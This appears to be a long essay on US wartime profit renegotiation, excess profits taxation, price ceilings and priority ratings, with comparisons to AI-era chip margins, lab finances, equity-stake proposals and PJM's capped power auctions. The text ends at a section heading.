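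The military departments explained their opposition to the 6 percent limit in the *Joint Statement by the War, Navy and Treasury Departments* (1943), which the Maritime Commission joined. They argued that a uniform percentage rewards high costs, much like the banned cost-plus-a-percentage contract. It also treats a firm that spent years and its own money developing an instrument the same as a firm that received a free plant from the government and the first firm's know-how. The Senate dropped the limit, and Congress passed section 403, which set no percentage.

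### Which firms had to answer

Section 403 applied to contracts with the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission. Later changes added the Treasury, the War Shipping Administration and four subsidiaries of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Each new contract above $100,000 had to contain a renegotiation clause. The section also covered older contracts, with or without a clause, unless the government had made the final payment before 28 April 1942. A firm was exempt from review only if its war sales for the year, together with those of companies under the same control, came to $100,000 or less.

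Officials could also review subcontractors at every level, including those that made machines for producing war goods. For these firms, officials estimated how much of their customers' output was war work. If 60 percent of the customers' sales were open to review, so were 60 percent of the machine maker's sales to them. Firms that sold under a legal price ceiling could still be reviewed. Producers of ore, coal, crude oil and timber were exempt up to the first form in which industry could use the material.

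Renegotiation could reach companies with no government contract, such as the Alexander Wool Combing Company of Massachusetts. It combed wool for private companies and knew that some of the wool would end up in government orders, but did not know where the rest went. The War Department found $67,500 of the company's profits over two years excessive.

### From the first letter to the refund

Paul Boyd, a grocery executive who joined the War Department's price adjustment board, described the renegotiation procedure as it stood in late 1943 (Boyd, in *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation*). A central office assigned each firm to a single department, whose decision bound all the others. The office used summaries of income tax returns from the Bureau of Internal Revenue to find firms worth reviewing, then wrote to them for their accounts. For the 1942 review, a manufacturer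 sent its balance sheets and income statements for 1941, 1942 and 1943 to date. It also separated its war sales from its other sales, reported pay above $10,000, and listed any loans or buildings the government had provided.

Two analysts decided whether to proceed with renegotiation. A negotiator, who could not have a financial interest in the company, then worked through the figures with a cost analyst and met the company's executives. The negotiator and cost analyst normally relied on reports from the company's outside accountants and did not audit the books. In September 1943 the War Department had 1,819 people working on renegotiation, including 803 stenographers and clerks. Most of the specialists came from private business and expected to return to it.

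The boards reviewed each contractor's war business for the year as a whole, so a loss on one contract could offset a gain on another. The 1942 law referred only to renegotiating contract prices, and officials asked in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942) for express authority for the wider review they were already doing. The boards handled fixed-price work separately from cost-plus-a-fixed-fee work.

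Renegotiation boards had no formula for deciding how much profit to allow, but they started from what the firm and its industry had earned before the war. They could allow more to a firm that had cut its prices or costs, saved materials and labour, delivered on time, invented something useful, taken real risks, or taught a competitor to make the same item. They expected a thinner margin on a very large volume of sales, especially if the government had paid for the plant. If a firm had profited just by charging high prices, the board moved its profit towards the fee that a fixed-fee contract would have paid, since the high prices had protected the firm from risk. Boards judged profits before tax, and a shortage of working capital didn't entitle a firm to keep excess profit.

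Most cases ended in a signed agreement. The firm paid cash, often in instalments, reduced its prices on future deliveries, or did both. The agreement was final unless officials found fraud or the firm's estimates turned out to be badly wrong. If the firm refused to sign, the case went to the War Department's board and then to the under secretary, who could set the amount himself. The government could then deduct that amount from what it owed the firm, or tell the firm's customers to withhold it.

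The 1942 law gave no explicit right of appeal. Boyd argued that a firm could sue to recover what the government had withheld unless the firm had signed an agreement.

### The 1943 amendments and the Lichter case

Congress rewrote the renegotiation rules in the Revenue Act of 1943, which became law in February 1944. The act raised the exemption from $100,000 to $500,000 of war sales a year. It also created a War Contracts Price Adjustment Board to set uniform policy and wrote into law a list of factors much like the one the boards were already using. A firm that rejected a decision could now take it to the Tax Court, which decided the case afresh and could raise or lower the figure.

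The departments fought several of the changes while the bill was in the Senate. In comments printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Data on Renegotiation of Contracts* (1943), they asked for a narrower review in a different court. They strongly opposed reopening signed agreements, which by then covered more than $5 billion in refunds and specific price cuts. They also objected to a House proposal to exempt makers of machine tools, grinding wheels and other goods that war factories used but that did not become part of a weapon, and Congress kept the wider coverage.

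Three firms that had never gone to the Tax Court refused to pay, arguing that renegotiation was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Lichter v. United States* (1948). The Court reasoned that if Congress could conscript soldiers, it could also take back part of a supplier's profit, especially since the supplier was still sure of a reasonable return. It found the term "excessive profits" definite enough because courts already applied phrases like "just and reasonable" rates, and it considered a recovery more like a price control or a tax than a seizure of property.

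Jacob and Jennie Lichter, whose firm did fireproofing work in Cincinnati, had a fairly good complaint. They said they had won all nine subcontracts through competitive bidding, that only two were worth more than $100,000, and that they had signed those two before the law existed. The Court refused to consider these arguments because the Lichters had not gone to the Tax Court when they could have. It acknowledged that such a power was "capable of gross abuse". Justice Jackson dissented in two of the three cases.

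The decision rests on Congress's power to wage war, and the Court relied heavily on the emergency of 1942. A government that wanted to review AI profits in peacetime could not count on the same reasoning to justify reviewing contracts already signed. It could put a review clause in new contracts, and a company that objected could decline the work.

### How the excess profits tax shrank the refunds

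The excess profits tax applied to corporations, which paid a high rate on earnings above their normal profit. A company calculated its normal profit either from its average earnings in 1936–39 or as a percentage of its invested capital. The rate was 90 percent from 1942 and rose to 95 percent in 1944, with an overall limit on how much of a company's income the federal government could take. The government promised to return 10 percent of the tax after the war. *Renegotiation and Federal Taxation* discusses this credit and its effect on refunds.

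When a board found $100 of excessive profit, the firm had usually already paid tax on that $100 or was about to. The government credited the tax against the refund the firm owed and collected only the difference.

Lincoln Electric of Cleveland, a leading maker of welding equipment, had to refund $3.25 million of its 1942 profits. According to *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (Wilson 2010), this cost the firm about $600,000 after tax. The tax rules roughly account for that figure. Of each dollar of excess profit, the firm paid 90 cents in tax and could expect 9 cents back after the war, so it stood to keep 19 cents, or $617,500 of the $3.25 million.

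| Case | Profit found excessive | Credit for tax | Net cost to the firm | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Electric, 1942 | $3,250,000 | about $2,650,000 | about $600,000 | 18% |
| Pournall (machine parts), 1943 | $628,373 | $514,664 | $113,709 | 18% |
| Alexander Wool Combing, two years | $67,500 | $51,617 | $15,883 | 24% |
| Lichter (fireproofing), 1942 | $70,000 | $42,981 | $27,019 | 39% |
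| Whole programme, 1942–45 | about $11 billion | about $7 billion | about $4 billion | 36% |

The Lichters ran a partnership, so their credit came from personal income tax. The programme totals are from the War Contracts Price Adjustment Board's final report, which Smith summarizes. The recoveries came from $223 billion of sales and equalled 4.9 percent of that amount gross and 1.8 percent net. The programme cost roughly $40 million to run, or about a cent for each net dollar recovered.

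Renegotiation cut average pretax margins from 18.5 to 10.8 percent of sales, according to John Perry Miller's 1949 study of military pricing, which Wilson cites. A cut that large requires refunds of about 8.6 percent of sales, more than the 4.9 percent in the official totals. The two figures are probably consistent if Miller's average covers only the firms that had to pay refunds. In that case, those firms made about $127 billion of the sales, and firms that the boards cleared made the rest.

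### Whether the boards punished efficient firms

James Lincoln, who owned and ran Lincoln Electric, objected to the whole proceeding before he met the Navy's officials in September 1943. He published his correspondence with James Forrestal, the under secretary of the Navy, and took the dispute to court. In a 1942 pamphlet called *Dictatorship over United States Industry*, the Northern Pump Company of Minneapolis accused the government of sabotaging production. Both said that the system penalized efficient firms, because a company that cut its costs faster than expected would show a large profit and a board would then take it away.

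The firms were right that high earnings drew attention, but the excess profits tax weakened their incentive to cut costs much more. If Lincoln Electric saved $100, the tax left it $19, counting the postwar credit, before any board looked at its accounts. A hostile board could take at most that $19. The departments themselves complained that heavy taxes encouraged waste, because most of any extra $100 a company spent would otherwise have gone to the Treasury in tax.

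The $19 was still an incentive, but whether a firm kept it depended on whether the board could tell an efficient producer from an expensive one. Boards were supposed to reward low costs, but they were also supposed to allow a lower margin as volume rose, and an efficient firm tends to get more orders. A manager who expected the board to settle on a customary profit percentage, regardless of the factors it was supposed to weigh, would have had no reason to cut costs.

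There is little evidence of how boards weighed efficiency. Each settlement came with a written justification, but that went into the government's files. The partners in the Pournall case complained that the order against them relied on undisclosed data and contained no findings. The departments objected when the House proposed giving firms a statement of reasons on request. Lincoln's charge is therefore hard to prove or dismiss. Critics of his firms can point out that the average margin after renegotiation was 10.8 percent, well above the 6 percent the House had voted for.

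Industry's other complaints hold up better. Boards refused to count money set aside for converting factories back to peacetime work as a cost, though every manufacturer knew it would have to pay for the conversion. Farmers and wage earners also did well out of the war but faced no such review. Companies could not know their income for a year until long after it ended. The under secretary of war did not rule on the Lichters' 1942 profits until October 1944, and the Supreme Court did not settle the case until 1948.

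### Whether it bought speed and spared the country a scandal

Forrestal and Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, argued that renegotiation made quick contracts possible. A purchasing officer could accept an uncertain price because somebody would correct it later, and the public would not read about fortunes made while soldiers were dying.

A pretax margin of 18.5 percent before refunds shows that many initial prices were far too high, although some of that margin came from costs that fell once production got going. But officers who expect a later correction have less reason to bargain, and correcting profits does not reduce inflated costs. The War Department's repricing clauses also allowed a quick start, and they left the firm a reason to economize. *The Control of War Profits in the United States and Canada* (Withrow 1942) contrasts the American approach with that of Canada, which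 planned its purchasing to prevent excessive profits. Canada was buying much less, so its officials could probably be more careful.

Scandal was the stronger concern. Hensel and McClung thought limits on munitions profits mattered chiefly for morale, since profits were a small part of what the war cost. After the First World War, people repeated an unsubstantiated claim that it had created 23,000 millionaires. In December 1943, when the Senate's version of the tax bill threatened to weaken renegotiation, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau warned that it could lead to a scandal, and newspaper columnists told businessmen that they were setting themselves up for blame after the war.

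No equivalent of the Nye hearings followed in the late 1940s. The War Contracts Price Adjustment Board gave renegotiation some of the credit and said it had also made firms price more closely, but the Board was reporting on its own work. Taxes deserve credit as well, because even without renegotiation they would have left firms only about $4 billion of the $11 billion. Renegotiation's distinctive contribution was the review of individual companies, which let both the government and contractors say that somebody had checked. By the end of the war many contractors preferred the system to the alternatives, partly because a settled case protected them from being called profiteers.

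### The Renegotiation Board, 1951–1979

The wartime law expired at the end of 1945, but officials were still working through some 120,000 contracts and had finished about 98 percent of them by May 1948. Congress brought back a limited version of the law that year. After the Korean War began, it passed the Renegotiation Act of 1951, which set up a separate agency, the Renegotiation Board.

Congress argued again about small firms. The House wanted to review any firm with more than $100,000 of defence sales. The Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation Act of 1951* (1951) defended the $500,000 threshold because the lower figure would mean about five times as many cases for very little extra money, and there weren't enough experienced people to judge them. Excess profits at smaller firms could be left to the excess profits tax, which Congress had revived for the Korean War. The board continued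 to judge a full year at once. The Joint Committee on Taxation's later staff paper, *Present Renegotiation Procedures and Suggestions Received for Changes in the Act*, explains that this spared both sides from dividing overheads among contracts and let firms reuse their tax accounts.

Renegotiation cost companies more after the excess profits tax ended with 1953. With an ordinary corporate tax of about 50 percent, a firm lost about half of every dollar it refunded, whereas Lincoln Electric had lost less than a fifth. Defence manufacturers' lobbies opposed the board throughout, and by the time Smith wrote in 1969, renegotiation was one of the most disputed parts of military buying. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 took another approach by requiring contractors to certify their cost data before the parties agreed on a price. Congress let the board's authority to review new profits lapse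 in 1976 and closed the board in March 1979, when a *Washington Post* headline described it as a rare government unit that made a profit.

### Where the profit sits in the AI supply chain

In the 1940s, renegotiation dealt with profits spread across thousands of manufacturers. In the AI buildout, much of the profit goes to Nvidia, which designs the chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8 percent. Operating income, which also deducts research and overheads, was $77.5 billion, or 66.9 percent of revenue, compared with the average of 18.5 percent from which wartime boards started.

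Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt training campus at $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion of computing equipment. Suppose a government hires a firm to build one and pays a fixed fee of 4 percent of the cost, or $0.33 billion. Suppose also that Nvidia receives half of the equipment money, $2.8 billion, and earns its company-wide operating margin on it. Nvidia's profit on the campus is then $1.87 billion, nearly six times the builder's fee. The government reimburses the builder for the chips as an allowable cost, so about $75 million of the builder's fee is 4 percent of Nvidia's profit.

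| What the government does | Saving on an $8.2 billion campus |
|---|---|
| Halves the builder's fee, from 4 to 2 percent | $0.16 billion |
| Pays the builder no fee at all | $0.33 billion |
| Cuts the chip designer's margin to the wartime 10.8 percent of sales | $1.76 billion |

Even if only a quarter of the equipment money went to Nvidia, its profit would be almost three times the fee. Limits on fees and executive salaries, which the Navy enforced in wartime construction, would therefore leave most of the profit uncontrolled.

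The wartime rule on machine makers would cover Nvidia. If 5 percent of the computing that Nvidia's customers sold went to government work, a board could review 5 percent of Nvidia's sales to them. Applying that share to the whole quarter's revenue and cutting the profit margin on it to 10.8 percent would give a refund of about $3.6 billion. With the federal corporate tax at 21 percent, each refunded dollar would bring the Treasury about 79 cents it would not otherwise have collected, compared with 36 cents in the wartime programme.

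A modern board would have trouble defending 10.8 percent, though. Nvidia designed the chips with its own money, a factor the wartime boards gave weight to. Its margin also encourages competitors to build rival chips, which they would have less reason to do if they expected to refund the profits. The 1943 bill allowed officials to exempt ordinary commercial goods where competition was normal, and a similar exemption today might cover the chips. Part of the profit on each system also goes to TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, which an American board could not compel to refund anything.

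### Labs that lose money

An excess profits tax, even at the 1944 rate of 95 percent, raises no revenue from a company that is losing money. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI lost $7.8 billion from operations on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Those figures are old for a business growing this fast, and labs may turn profitable one at a time. American tax law also lets companies carry past losses forward, so a lab's first profitable years would yield less tax than its earnings suggest.

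Renegotiation differs because it covers only government work. Suppose a lab sells $1 billion of model access to federal agencies in a year and spends $400 million running the models. If the lab charges $900 million of its training costs to that business, it shows a loss of $300 million and refunds nothing. If it charges $450 million, it shows a profit of $150 million, and a board that allowed a profit of 10.8 percent of sales after the refund would ask for about $47 million back. The lab trains one model for all its customers, so the refund depends on how officials let it divide the training costs among them. Under the 1943 rules, they would generally have accepted the firm's usual accounting method.

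### Shares, levies and buybacks in 2026

Because a lab can be worth a great deal while losing money, some of the 2026 proposals target its shares. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give American sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity (as cited in Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1 to 5 percent, donated to a public wealth fund that would share returns with citizens, and reports that talks with the White House began more than a year earlier.

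Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a 50 percent levy that the companies would pay in shares. A third approach limits how contractors use their profits. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to identify underperforming defence firms that were buying back shares or paying dividends, and to restrict such payouts in future contracts.

| Instrument | What the government gets | Effect on a lab that loses money | Position in December 2026 |
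|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | Profit on government work that officials find excessive | Depends on how the lab divides its costs | Abolished in 1979 |
| Excess profits tax | A share of profit above a normal level | None | Not in force |
| OpenAI's reported plan | Up to 5 percent of the shares | Government gains if the company's value rises | Reported talks; no transfer publicly known |
| Sanders's levy | 50 percent, paid in shares | The same, on a larger scale | A proposal, not law |
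| Buyback limits | Nothing directly; the firm keeps the cash | Little, since it has no profits to distribute | In force by executive order, for underperforming defence contractors |

A 5 percent stake in a lab worth $800 billion would be worth $40 billion, even in a year when a profits tax would raise nothing. The government could get cash from the stake only by selling shares or receiving dividends, and the stake would be worthless if the lab failed.

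Government shareholdings are a poor remedy for overcharging. If a profitable lab overcharges the government by a dollar, the Treasury gets 21 cents back in corporate tax, and a 5 percent stake in the remaining 79 cents is worth about 4 cents more, so the government still loses 75 cents. With a 50 percent stake it would lose about 40 cents, whereas a renegotiation board that spotted the overcharge could recover all of it. A stake also gives officials a reason to welcome higher prices for the lab's other customers.

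A stake in the labs would not affect Nvidia's margin either, unless Nvidia counted among the leading AI companies. The buyback limits don't affect it, because they were written for arms makers. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter, 43 percent of its net income, and in September its board approved another $150 billion of repurchases. A ban on those payments would have kept the cash in the company without lowering the price of its chips for any customer, including the government.

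## Price ceilings

A *price ceiling* applies at the sale itself and covers every buyer, not just the government, whereas profit controls apply after the sale. The Office of Price Administration ran the American ceilings from 1942 to 1946. Since 2025 the country's largest grid operator has run a much smaller version for power plants, in a region where data centres account for much of the new demand.

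### How the wartime ceilings worked

The Emergency Price Control Act, which Roosevelt signed on 30 January 1942, let the price office set maximum prices and rents. A seller who thought a ceiling was too low had to protest to the price administrator, and could then appeal only to a special court that could not suspend the ceiling while it considered the case. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), ruling against a meat dealer who wanted to challenge a ceiling at his criminal trial.

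On 28 April 1942 the office issued the General Maximum Price Regulation, or "General Max", which froze most prices at the highest level each seller had charged in March. Manufacturers and wholesalers had to comply from 11 May and shops from 18 May. Losman and colleagues quote the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, then deputy administrator, who said the order was partly a way to gain time, because neither the Treasury nor Congress was planning taxes heavy enough to curb inflation.

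Officials could impose a freeze within weeks because it required no study of costs. But two shops on the same street could have different legal prices, and customers had no easy way to spot a violation. The freeze also did not cover much of the food supply. Between 1941 and 1942, wholesale prices rose 29 percent for farm products, compared with 7 percent for goods other than farm products and food.

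The Stabilization Act of 2 October 1942 closed most of that gap, raising coverage from 60 to 90 percent of food sold at retail. It also extended control to wages, because a firm whose payroll rises while its prices are fixed eventually has to stop producing. From 3 October employers needed the War Labor Board's approval to change wage rates, and the board would not normally approve rates above those of 15 September. Its existing rule of thumb, the "Little Steel" formula, allowed a rise of 15 percent to match the increase in living costs between January 1941 and May 1942. Employers who could not offer higher pay began to compete for workers by offering health insurance.

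Prices still crept up, and in April 1943 Roosevelt ordered officials to prevent further increases. They cut some food prices, paid subsidies so that producers could absorb the cuts, and replaced many of the March freezes with ceilings in dollars and cents. Local volunteer panels checked the shops.

Most finished weapons stayed outside this system. In the autumn of 1942 the price office agreed to leave purely military goods to the War and Navy Departments, but it kept controlling the prices of many materials used in them. A new tank had no March 1942 price, and any ceiling would soon have been out of date because designs kept changing and costs kept falling, which also made weapons hard to price in contracts. The departments were the only customers, so they could bargain, and renegotiation recovered part of what they overpaid.

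### Why a ceiling creates a shortage

Suppose mines supply 20 + 2*p* million pounds of a metal when the price is *p* cents a pound, and buyers want 140 − 2*p* million pounds. At 30 cents both amounts are 80 million pounds, and the market clears. With a ceiling of 20 cents, the mines supply only 60 million pounds while buyers want 100 million.

With only 60 million pounds available, some buyers left without metal would pay as much as 40 cents, more than it would have cost with no ceiling. A black marketeer can profit from the gap between that price and the ceiling. Officials can ration the 60 million pounds by priority or quota, or pay for more supply.

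| Policy | Output (million pounds) | Unmet demand at the legal price | Mines receive | Subsidy included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling (30 cents) | 80 | 0 | $24 million | None |
| Ceiling of 20 cents | 60 | 40 | $12 million | None |
| Ceiling, plus 10 cents on output above 60 | 80 | 20 | $18 million | $2 million |
| Ceiling, plus 20 cents on output above 60 | 100 | 0 | $28 million | $8 million |

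The last policy ends the shortage without rationing, but it costs more than having no ceiling and draws extra miners and machinery into producing the metal. The third policy yields as much metal as the free market for three-quarters of the money, but someone still has to decide which buyers go without.

### The premium plan for copper, lead and zinc

The government chose something like the third policy for copper, lead and zinc. It gave each mining company a quota, paid the ceiling price up to the quota, and added a premium for output above it. That avoided a windfall for the low-cost mines.

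Losman and colleagues give the copper premium as 17 cents a pound, but that looks like the full price of the extra copper, made up of a ceiling of about 12 cents and a basic premium of 5. Their other figures fit this reading. American mines produced about 2.2 billion pounds in 1943, so a subsidy of almost $25 million on 21 percent of the supply works out to between 5 and 6 cents a pound. They also report that buying all the copper at 20 cents would have cost another $137.6 million, more than five times the subsidy, and that the plan saved the government roughly $1 billion on the three metals.

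That overstates the gain to the Treasury, because the excess profits tax would have taken back much of the extra money low-cost mines earned at a higher price. Even with the premium, copper output rose only about 14 percent between 1941 and 1943, then fell in 1944 because the mines were short of workers. The War Labor Board had to allow nonferrous miners raises above its formula.

### What happened to prices

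Consumer prices rose by about 8 percent a year between 1940 and 1942, by 6 percent in 1943, and by only 2 percent a year from then until 1945. Congress let the controls lapse on 30 June 1946, and consumer prices jumped almost 6 percent in July alone. A weaker law brought some ceilings back for a few months, but by 1948 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index was 34 percent above its 1945 average.

Wartime price figures leave out the increases that sellers hid. Hugh Rockoff, a historian of American price controls, described their methods in *Drastic Measures* (1984) and other work. Butchers put more fat in hamburger, and confectioners made candy bars smaller and used poorer ingredients. Clothing makers dropped their cheap lines, so shoppers had to buy more expensive ones. There were also black markets, notably in meat and petrol. Rockoff still concluded that the controls held prices down substantially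 while they lasted.

In early 1944 union leaders argued that living costs had risen 43.5 percent since January 1941, while the official index showed a rise of 23.4 percent. A committee of economists under Wesley Mitchell examined the claim and estimated that the index understated the increase by roughly 3 to 5 points. If the committee was right, hidden price increases were real but much smaller than the inflation that followed decontrol.

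Economists disagree about what that later inflation means. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), argued that much of the 1946 jump reflected price increases that had already happened under the ceilings but had been hidden. The money supply had roughly doubled during the war, and they thought prices had to catch up eventually. Galbraith thought the controls had also helped the government get its munitions, because people who trusted that their money would buy cars and houses after the war kept working for pay they could not yet spend.

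The two positions are partly compatible. The record supports Friedman and Schwartz on where prices ended up, since the ceilings did nothing to shrink the stock of money. But Mitchell's estimate suggests that most of the increase came after the war, as Galbraith's account requires. Postponing inflation also changed who paid for it. Someone who bought a savings bond at 2.9 percent in 1945 and cashed it in 1948 lost about a fifth of its purchasing power.

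The ceilings were only one reason prices stayed fairly stable during the war. Higher taxes and bond sales also reduced spending, and factories had stopped making cars and most other durable goods that people might have bought with their wages.

### PJM's capped power auctions

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It pays power plants for the electricity they generate and for being available during peak demand. An auction sets the price of this availability, called *capacity*. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every plant it accepts receives the same price. At $325 per megawatt-day, a plant with 1,000 megawatts of reliable output earns about $119 million a year.

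PJM's auction price rose more than ninefold from one auction to the next, from $28.92 for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. PJM then agreed on a price cap and floor with the governors of its states, and federal regulators approved them. The deal at first covered two auctions (PJM, 2025) and later four. All three auctions held so far under the deal have ended at the cap.

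| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Price in a simulation with no cap | Reserve above peak demand | Target reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | (no cap yet) | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | (no cap yet) | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

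PJM's latest auction, in July 2026, left it 6,831 megawatts short of the supply it needs to keep expected blackouts to one day in ten years. The price cap directly caused very little of this shortfall. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of rerunning the auction with the same offers and no cap. The price rose by 71 percent and the total bill by $13.3 billion, but supply rose by only 77 megawatts. In the previous auction, plants offered about 810 megawatts at prices above the cap, equal to roughly an eighth of that year's shortfall.

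Supply barely responded because nobody can build a power station in the time available. PJM held the July auction about 23 months before the supply year began, and its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) puts the wait for gas turbines and large transformers at three to four years. A very large data centre can come online in 12 to 18 months. Developers also face local permit fights, and since 2020 they have abandoned about 24,000 megawatts of projects that already had agreements to connect to the grid.

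The simulation can't settle the question, though, because PJM does not know what owners would have offered had they expected no cap. Its shortfall report lists the cap among five causes of the shortage. Some neighbouring regions paid more, so owners priced their offers based on what they could earn there. A cap that politicians have already extended once may also put off investors who need high prices for many years. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" and said the system brings in neither new plants nor offers to use less power.

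Without the cap, another $13.3 billion would have gone almost entirely to existing plants, though buyers with their own plants or long-term contracts would have avoided part of the bill. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres, as Howland reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The cap therefore spared households from paying still more for a shortage they had done little to cause.

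PJM's main remedy resembles the copper premium. PJM wants to make a one-off "backstop" purchase of new capacity on separate terms and charge the cost to the large users driving the shortage. Federal regulators accepted only part of the plan in September 2026 because they had concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM submitted a new version on 29 October and hopes to begin on 1 March 2027.

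Jefferies analysts, cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026), think the purchase could fall from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. If so, much of the shortage reflected demand from data centres that nobody was going to build on schedule.

A second reform would have rationed power in an emergency by letting PJM cut off large new users unless they brought matching generation. Regulators rejected most of the plan in October because it appeared discriminatory and intruded on the powers of the states, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM had scheduled the last auction under the cap for December 2026.

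### Whether anyone has capped chips or computing

No government seems to have capped the price of memory chips, AI chips or rented computing. Pressure is greatest in memory. In July 2026 the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, called prices "abnormally high" (Morales (2026), *Memory chip boss admits RAM prices are 'abnormally high'*). The same month the industry group SEMI wrote to senior US officials that any attempt to steer prices or production would deepen the shortage (Constantin (2026), *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). SEMI represents companies that gain from high prices, so its letter is evidence only that they feared intervention.

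China has come closest to imposing a price ceiling. In 2018 its antitrust officials investigated Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron after customers complained about memory chip prices, but they did not announce one.

*Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) describes a US threat to raise tariffs unless Samsung and SK Hynix expand production in the United States. These tariffs, Washington's main threat against the two Korean firms, would tend to make memory more expensive for American buyers.

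### A ceiling on foreign producers

An American ceiling would limit what buyers in the United States may pay, but it could not make Korean companies sell there. Those companies hold more than 70 percent of the world market for DRAM, the main type of memory, according to the US trade representative. If the American price were lower than the price in Japan or the Gulf, they would sell more there, just as power plants looked to sell to PJM's neighbours. Micron, though American, would want to do the same. During the war the government bought many imported materials itself and resold them at the ceiling price, absorbing the loss. It could do that with memory, but the Treasury would then have to cover the difference between the market price and the ceiling.

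A price ceiling is easier to impose on Nvidia because it is an American company, and its margin is so wide that it would still profit at a much lower price. Galbraith observed that officials find it easiest to fix prices where a few firms already set them, as they do for AI chips. But TSMC's factories and the supply of memory limit how many chips can be made, so a lower price would not produce more of them, and someone would have to choose who got them.

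The cloud company might also keep the saving rather than pass it on to its customers. A ceiling 25 percent below Nvidia's price would save the company $0.7 billion of the $2.8 billion it would pay Nvidia for the 200-megawatt campus, but if computing stayed scarce, the company could charge customers as much as before. A government that paid for the campus on cost-plus terms would collect the saving itself. For other customers to benefit, officials would have to cap the rent on computing too, much as General Max covered manufacturers, wholesalers and shops together.

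Cloud companies could evade a rent ceiling by offering slower connections between chips or by making customers buy other services along with the computing. Wartime sellers did much the same when they put more fat in hamburger and used tie-in sales. Google and Microsoft could also rent out fewer chips and use the rest for their own AI products. New chips would need new ceilings every year, the same problem that had kept weapons out of the wartime system.

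A premium for extra output suits foreign producers better than a ceiling because they could choose whether to accept it, but it would not work quickly. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package fast memory for AI chips, and Lee reports that mass production there will not start until the second half of 2029. Its subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans for two memory plants in New York, worth about $45 billion, after it struggled to get American permission to send equipment to its factory in China.

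## Priority ratings and the allocation of scarce materials

Under a price ceiling, buyers want more goods than are available, so someone has to decide who gets them. Wartime officials could assign priority ratings to orders or allocate set quantities of the supply. The government relied on ratings from 1940, but by 1942 steel mills could no longer tell from them which orders to fill first, and in 1943 officials began allocating the main metals by quantity. The Defense Production Act (DPA) still gives the US government both powers, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against an AI lab.

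### How the ratings lost their meaning

The Army and Navy Munitions Board, a joint planning office, began issuing priority ratings in the summer of 1940. A procurement officer marked a contract with a code such as A-1 or A-2. The contractor copied the code onto its orders for parts and metal, and its suppliers copied it onto theirs. A mill with a full order book then rolled steel for the A-1 orders first. The system could start almost at once because nobody had to know how much steel the country had or how much of it a tank needed.

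Ratings work as long as top-rated orders use a small part of the supply. But officers gave up nothing by granting an A-1, and goods ordered without one would probably arrive late, so military orders crowded into the top class. The board split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and contracts began to move up through those too. In June 1942 the board added a new series, AA-1 to AA-4, above A-1-a, with AAA above that for emergencies. This was *priority inflation*, in which officials kept issuing claims on the same steel and each claim did less to secure it.

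A firm with a good priority rating could order as much as it liked, as early as it liked, and sensible managers ordered extra in case the rating lost its value. The mills' order books therefore overstated what the war plants needed by an unknown amount.

The Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb, spent two years trying to get a usable rating. In the summer of 1942 the Army would give it only AA-3, the rating of an ordinary explosives plant, and AAA for particular items in an emergency. Leslie Groves, the engineer who took command in September, drafted a letter giving the project authority to assign AAA ratings itself and took it to Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, to sign. By Groves's account, Nelson refused until Groves said he would have to advise the president to abandon the project because the board would not cooperate.

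The AAA priority rating was too strong for the Manhattan Project's everyday orders because it displaced whatever a supplier was making, including other urgent weapons, while AA-3 was too weak. Groves finally got AA-1 for routine orders on 1 July 1944, just after construction employment on the project had peaked. Even the highest rating could not increase the supply of copper, which the project needed for the huge coils of the electromagnets that separated uranium at Oak Ridge. It borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury and wound the coils with that instead.

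### The Production Requirements Plan

The War Production Board first tried to replace ratings with quantities through the Production Requirements Plan. Joining was voluntary until July 1942, when the board made it compulsory for firms using more than $5,000 worth of metal a quarter. Each firm reported its stocks, its expected output for the next quarter and how much of that output fell under each rating. The board then told the firm how much of each metal it could buy.

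The plan's weakness was that it allocated materials plant by plant. A valve maker might sell to shipyards, refineries and aircraft factories, but the board dealt only with the firm's total. If the board cut the firm's copper by a fifth, nobody in Washington knew whether ships or bombers would be late. The armed services also disliked having civilian staff, working through thousands of forms, decide how much metal their contractors got.

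### The Controlled Materials Plan, step by step

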